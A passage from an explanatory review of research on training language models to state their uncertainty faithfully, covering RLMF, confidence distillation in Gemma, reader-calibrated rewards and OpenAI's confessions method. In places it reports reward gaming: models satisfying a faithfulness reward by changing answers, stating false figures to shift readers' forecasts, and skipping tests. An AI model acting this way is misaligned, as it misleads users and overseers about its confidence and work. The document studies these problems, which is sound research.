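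The feasibility argument is weaker than it looks. A developer can measure the agreement among samples by running the model many times, but a model writing a single answer has to predict that agreement. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that models might learn a shortcut instead, such as hedging whenever a question mentions someone obscure. They also point out that fine-tuning examples go out of date. If the model has since learned a fact, training it to answer "I don't know" teaches it to report doubt it doesn't have.

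### Training with metacognitive feedback

Reinforcement learning can avoid outdated examples by measuring the model's confidence again as training changes it. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, use this approach in a method called RLMF. (Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking.)

The model writes several responses to each question and gives a confidence for every sentence. A program estimates the model's internal confidence in each sentence from agreement among samples and rewards stated confidences close to that estimate. The total reward also includes terms for correct answers, calibration against the facts and the right format.

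These extra terms matter because a model can satisfy a faithfulness reward in two ways. If it answers A in 60% of its samples but states 90% confidence, it can lower its stated confidence to 60% or start answering A 90% of the time. The second change makes the model more faithful without making its statement more accurate.

The metacognitive part asks the model to predict how faithful each response is. Let $F$ be the share of sentences whose stated confidence is within a set distance of the internal estimate, and let $\hat F$ be the model's prediction of that share. The program computes

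$$Z = 1 - (\hat F - F)^2.$$

If a response's faithfulness reward is above the average for its group, the program multiplies the difference by $1 + Z$. Suppose a response is 0.2 above average and three of its four sentences are faithful, so $F = 0.75$. The difference grows to 0.392 if the model predicts 0.95 ($Z = 0.96$) and to 0.35 if it predicts 0.25 ($Z = 0.75$).

In this example, a much better prediction strengthens the training signal by only 12%, while the multiplier nearly doubles the signal whichever prediction the model makes. Liu and colleagues' main comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning therefore changes two things at once, so some of RLMF's advantage could come from giving more weight to faithful responses, whether or not the model judges itself accurately.

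The researchers trained three Qwen3 models and a Llama 3.1 model, ranging from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 2,000 PopQA questions. They had a Gemini model rewrite each response as hedged prose, replacing the numbers with suitable phrases. They compared the result with a prompting method called MetaFaith and with fine-tuning on hedged examples, the approach of *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*.

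The table gives averages over ten sets of questions for the two largest models. Faithfulness is a version of the score that weights confidence levels equally, and a perfect score is 1. The Brier score compares the models' internal confidence, not their stated confidence, with the facts.

| Method | Faithfulness, Llama | Accuracy, Llama | Brier, Llama | Faithfulness, Qwen | Accuracy, Qwen | Brier, Qwen |
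|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.36 | 0.63 | 51% | 0.29 |
| Fine-tuning on hedges | 0.66 | 31% | 0.29 | 0.67 | 38% | 0.41 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| RLMF, numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
| RLMF, words | 0.82 | 41% | 0.26 | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

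RLMF made both models much more faithful, and turning the numbers into words barely reduced their faithfulness. For comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.61, both with the MetaFaith prompt. The gains also held when the researchers trained on mathematics or other kinds of questions instead of PopQA.

Liu and colleagues report that RLMF beats ordinary reinforcement learning by up to 63%. The 63% is for Qwen, which ordinary reinforcement learning made slightly less faithful than it was before training. For Llama, the improvement is 9%, and ordinary reinforcement learning left the model's internal confidence closer to the facts than RLMF did.

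The choice of training questions also mattered. The researchers asked each model to rate how well its wording matched its confidence and trained on the questions with the highest and lowest ratings. When they trained Qwen on random questions instead, its faithfulness was 0.76 but its accuracy fell to 23%. A model can be quite faithful while giving many wrong answers if its wording reflects how unsure it is of them.

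Human judges preferred RLMF's hedged prose to the fine-tuned model's in 95% to 98% of comparisons, depending on whether they were judging variety, naturalness, helpfulness or fit to the context. The judges didn't have to estimate how likely the answers were to be right, so their preference doesn't show that the hedges gave readers the right level of confidence.

### Teaching Gemma to state its consistency

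Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried a simpler method on Gemma 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Before collecting evaluation data, Cacioli preregistered the method and which results would end the project. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. Cacioli then fine-tuned it to give its most common answer with a confidence from 5% to 95%, based on how many of the ten answers were right.

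The plan kept only the 1,107 questions where the most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. Nearly all of these had a target of 95%, so the model could do well in training by always saying "95%". On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered rules, these results meant the project should stop.

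Cacioli then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, which raised the AUROC to 0.774. A control experiment with shuffled confidence targets gave an AUROC of 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets rather than practice with the format. But the model now almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%, so its confidence separated more accurate answers from less accurate ones but was badly calibrated at both levels. Overall accuracy was still low, at 49.7%.

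Cacioli labels the second result exploratory. It comes from one model and one training run, and the lower accuracy means training changed the answers as well as the confidence. A probe on the untrained model's activations had reached an AUROC of up to 0.837, so the model's words still conveyed less than researchers could read from its activations.

Self-consistency is also a misleading name for Cacioli's targets, which measure how often the model is correct and so require an answer key. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, it is perfectly consistent, and a reward for faithful uncertainty would favour a confidence near 100%. Cacioli's target would be 5%, because none of the answers is right. The rescue is evidence that fine-tuning can teach a small model to flag answers that are likely to be wrong, but it doesn't test whether the model can learn to report its own consistency.

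Other targets are possible. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes training reasoning models to state the score that a probe gives them.

### Scoring the forecasts that readers make

A developer can also judge a hedge by the forecasts readers make after reading it. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text make calibrated forecasts. For example, a doctor might read a model's notes and estimate the probability of each possible diagnosis. If those estimates are calibrated, the model is linguistically calibrated for that doctor.

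The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the right answer. Suppose A is right in 60% of cases. If "probably A" leads the reader to give A a probability of 0.8, the expected reward is 0.6 ln 0.8 + 0.4 ln 0.2, or about −0.78. If "A, with 60% confidence" leads the reader to give it 0.6, the expected reward is about −0.67. Training therefore favors the second wording, and no one has to assign a number to "probably".

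The reward depends on a statement's effect on the reader's forecast. If a sceptical reader lowers every stated probability by 10 percentage points, the model gets the highest reward by writing "70%" when the right figure is 60%. The reader ends up with an accurate forecast, but the statement is false. A norm of assertion based on the speaker's own confidence would forbid it.

Band and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters in two stages. They first sampled many paragraphs from it on each topic and had another language model summarise them, expressing confidence according to how often each claim appeared. They trained the model to write such summaries, so it began the second stage with stated confidence that roughly matched how often claims appeared in its own samples. In the second stage, they used reinforcement learning with a simulated reader, in which one network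 listed the possible answers in a paragraph and another gave each a probability. The reward included a penalty for probabilities that didn't add up to 1.

The researchers then tested the paragraphs on people and told them to ignore what they already knew. On trivia questions, the readers' forecasts were at least as accurate as forecasts based on paragraphs from a model trained for factual accuracy, and much better calibrated. With simulated readers, the improvement also carried over to science and biomedical questions.

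The model could also write hedged biographies, although it hadn't trained on any. In its biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, it stated 75% confidence that he had been chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren. Some of the gain in accuracy on biographies came from making vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

This experiment used a model that is now old, but it showed that training on simulated readers can help real ones. Its main limitation is that readers were told to ignore their prior knowledge. A historian who already doubts A will interpret "probably A" differently from a newcomer, so text that is calibrated for one may not be calibrated for the other.

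### Training on people's decisions

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, base their simulated reader on real decisions. The task is to tell whether a person or an AI system wrote a short text. The model lists features for the reader to look for, without hedging or giving a verdict.

The researchers collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers who had read explanations by leading models. The volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time, even though the models were good at the task. The researchers then trained a simulator to predict how people would decide after reading a text and an explanation. The reward for an explanation is $1 + \ln q$, with a lower limit of −5, where $q$ is the probability the simulator gives to the correct decision. The reward is 0.49 when $q$ is 0.6 and −0.61 when $q$ is 0.2.

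In a randomised experiment, people who read explanations from a Qwen model trained this way were right an estimated 63.7% of the time. Shu and colleagues report that this beat the other training methods by 8% to 12%. Those methods included rewarding the model for its own correct verdicts and rewarding it for explanations that an AI judge preferred.

The simulator correctly predicted 71.0% of decisions on new texts, close to the 72.9% that the researchers present as a maximum. That maximum is the share of decisions that match the majority for each explanation. It is hard to interpret because each explanation had only about four decisions. With exactly four, the majority would match about 69% of decisions even if everyone had flipped a coin. The final experiment is better evidence because it measured people's decisions directly.

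### Confessions

OpenAI's "confessions" method rewards a different kind of self-report. After the model answers, it writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions. A judge scores this confession only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that took a shortcut isn't penalized for admitting it.

When a model confesses to something it did, such as skipping a test, a judge can often check the confession against the model's work. A confession about a fact is much harder to check. Yona and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 experiments as showing that models can learn to confess deliberate violations but that this doesn't carry over to hallucinations. They explain that a model can't report an error it doesn't represent as one.

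### Who can check the score, and what happens to confident mistakes

Suppose every sample says A and the model writes "The treaty was definitely signed in A", but the right year is B.

| Standard | What a checker needs | Score for the confident mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | An answer key | Brier penalty of 1 |
| The model's samples | Repeated access to the model | Full marks |
| The reader's forecast | An answer key and a reader, real or simulated | Logarithmic penalty of 3.0, if the reader gives A a probability of 0.95 |
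| Honesty of a confession | The model's work and a judge | Full marks for reporting no fault |

The main advantage of faithful uncertainty is that an auditor can check it on questions nobody can answer yet. But the auditor and developer have to agree on how to sample, because lowering the temperature makes the samples agree more often, which makes the same hedge look less faithful. To check a reader's forecast, they need the right answer and have to agree on whose forecasts count.

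Only the facts and the reader's forecast give the model a reason to lower its confidence in A. The reward used by Liu and colleagues includes correctness and calibration, which gives their models some protection against learning to express mistaken beliefs faithfully.

Hedges can also change how people treat statements without them. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants decided whether to accept a model's contributions to a joint task. When the researchers hedged every incorrect contribution and no correct ones, acceptance of the incorrect ones fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change for the correct ones. When the hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, acceptance of unhedged errors rose from 56% to 62%. That small rise may be due to chance. If it is real, people were treating the lack of a hedge as a sign that the model was right, which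 would make a faithful model's confident mistakes harder to catch.
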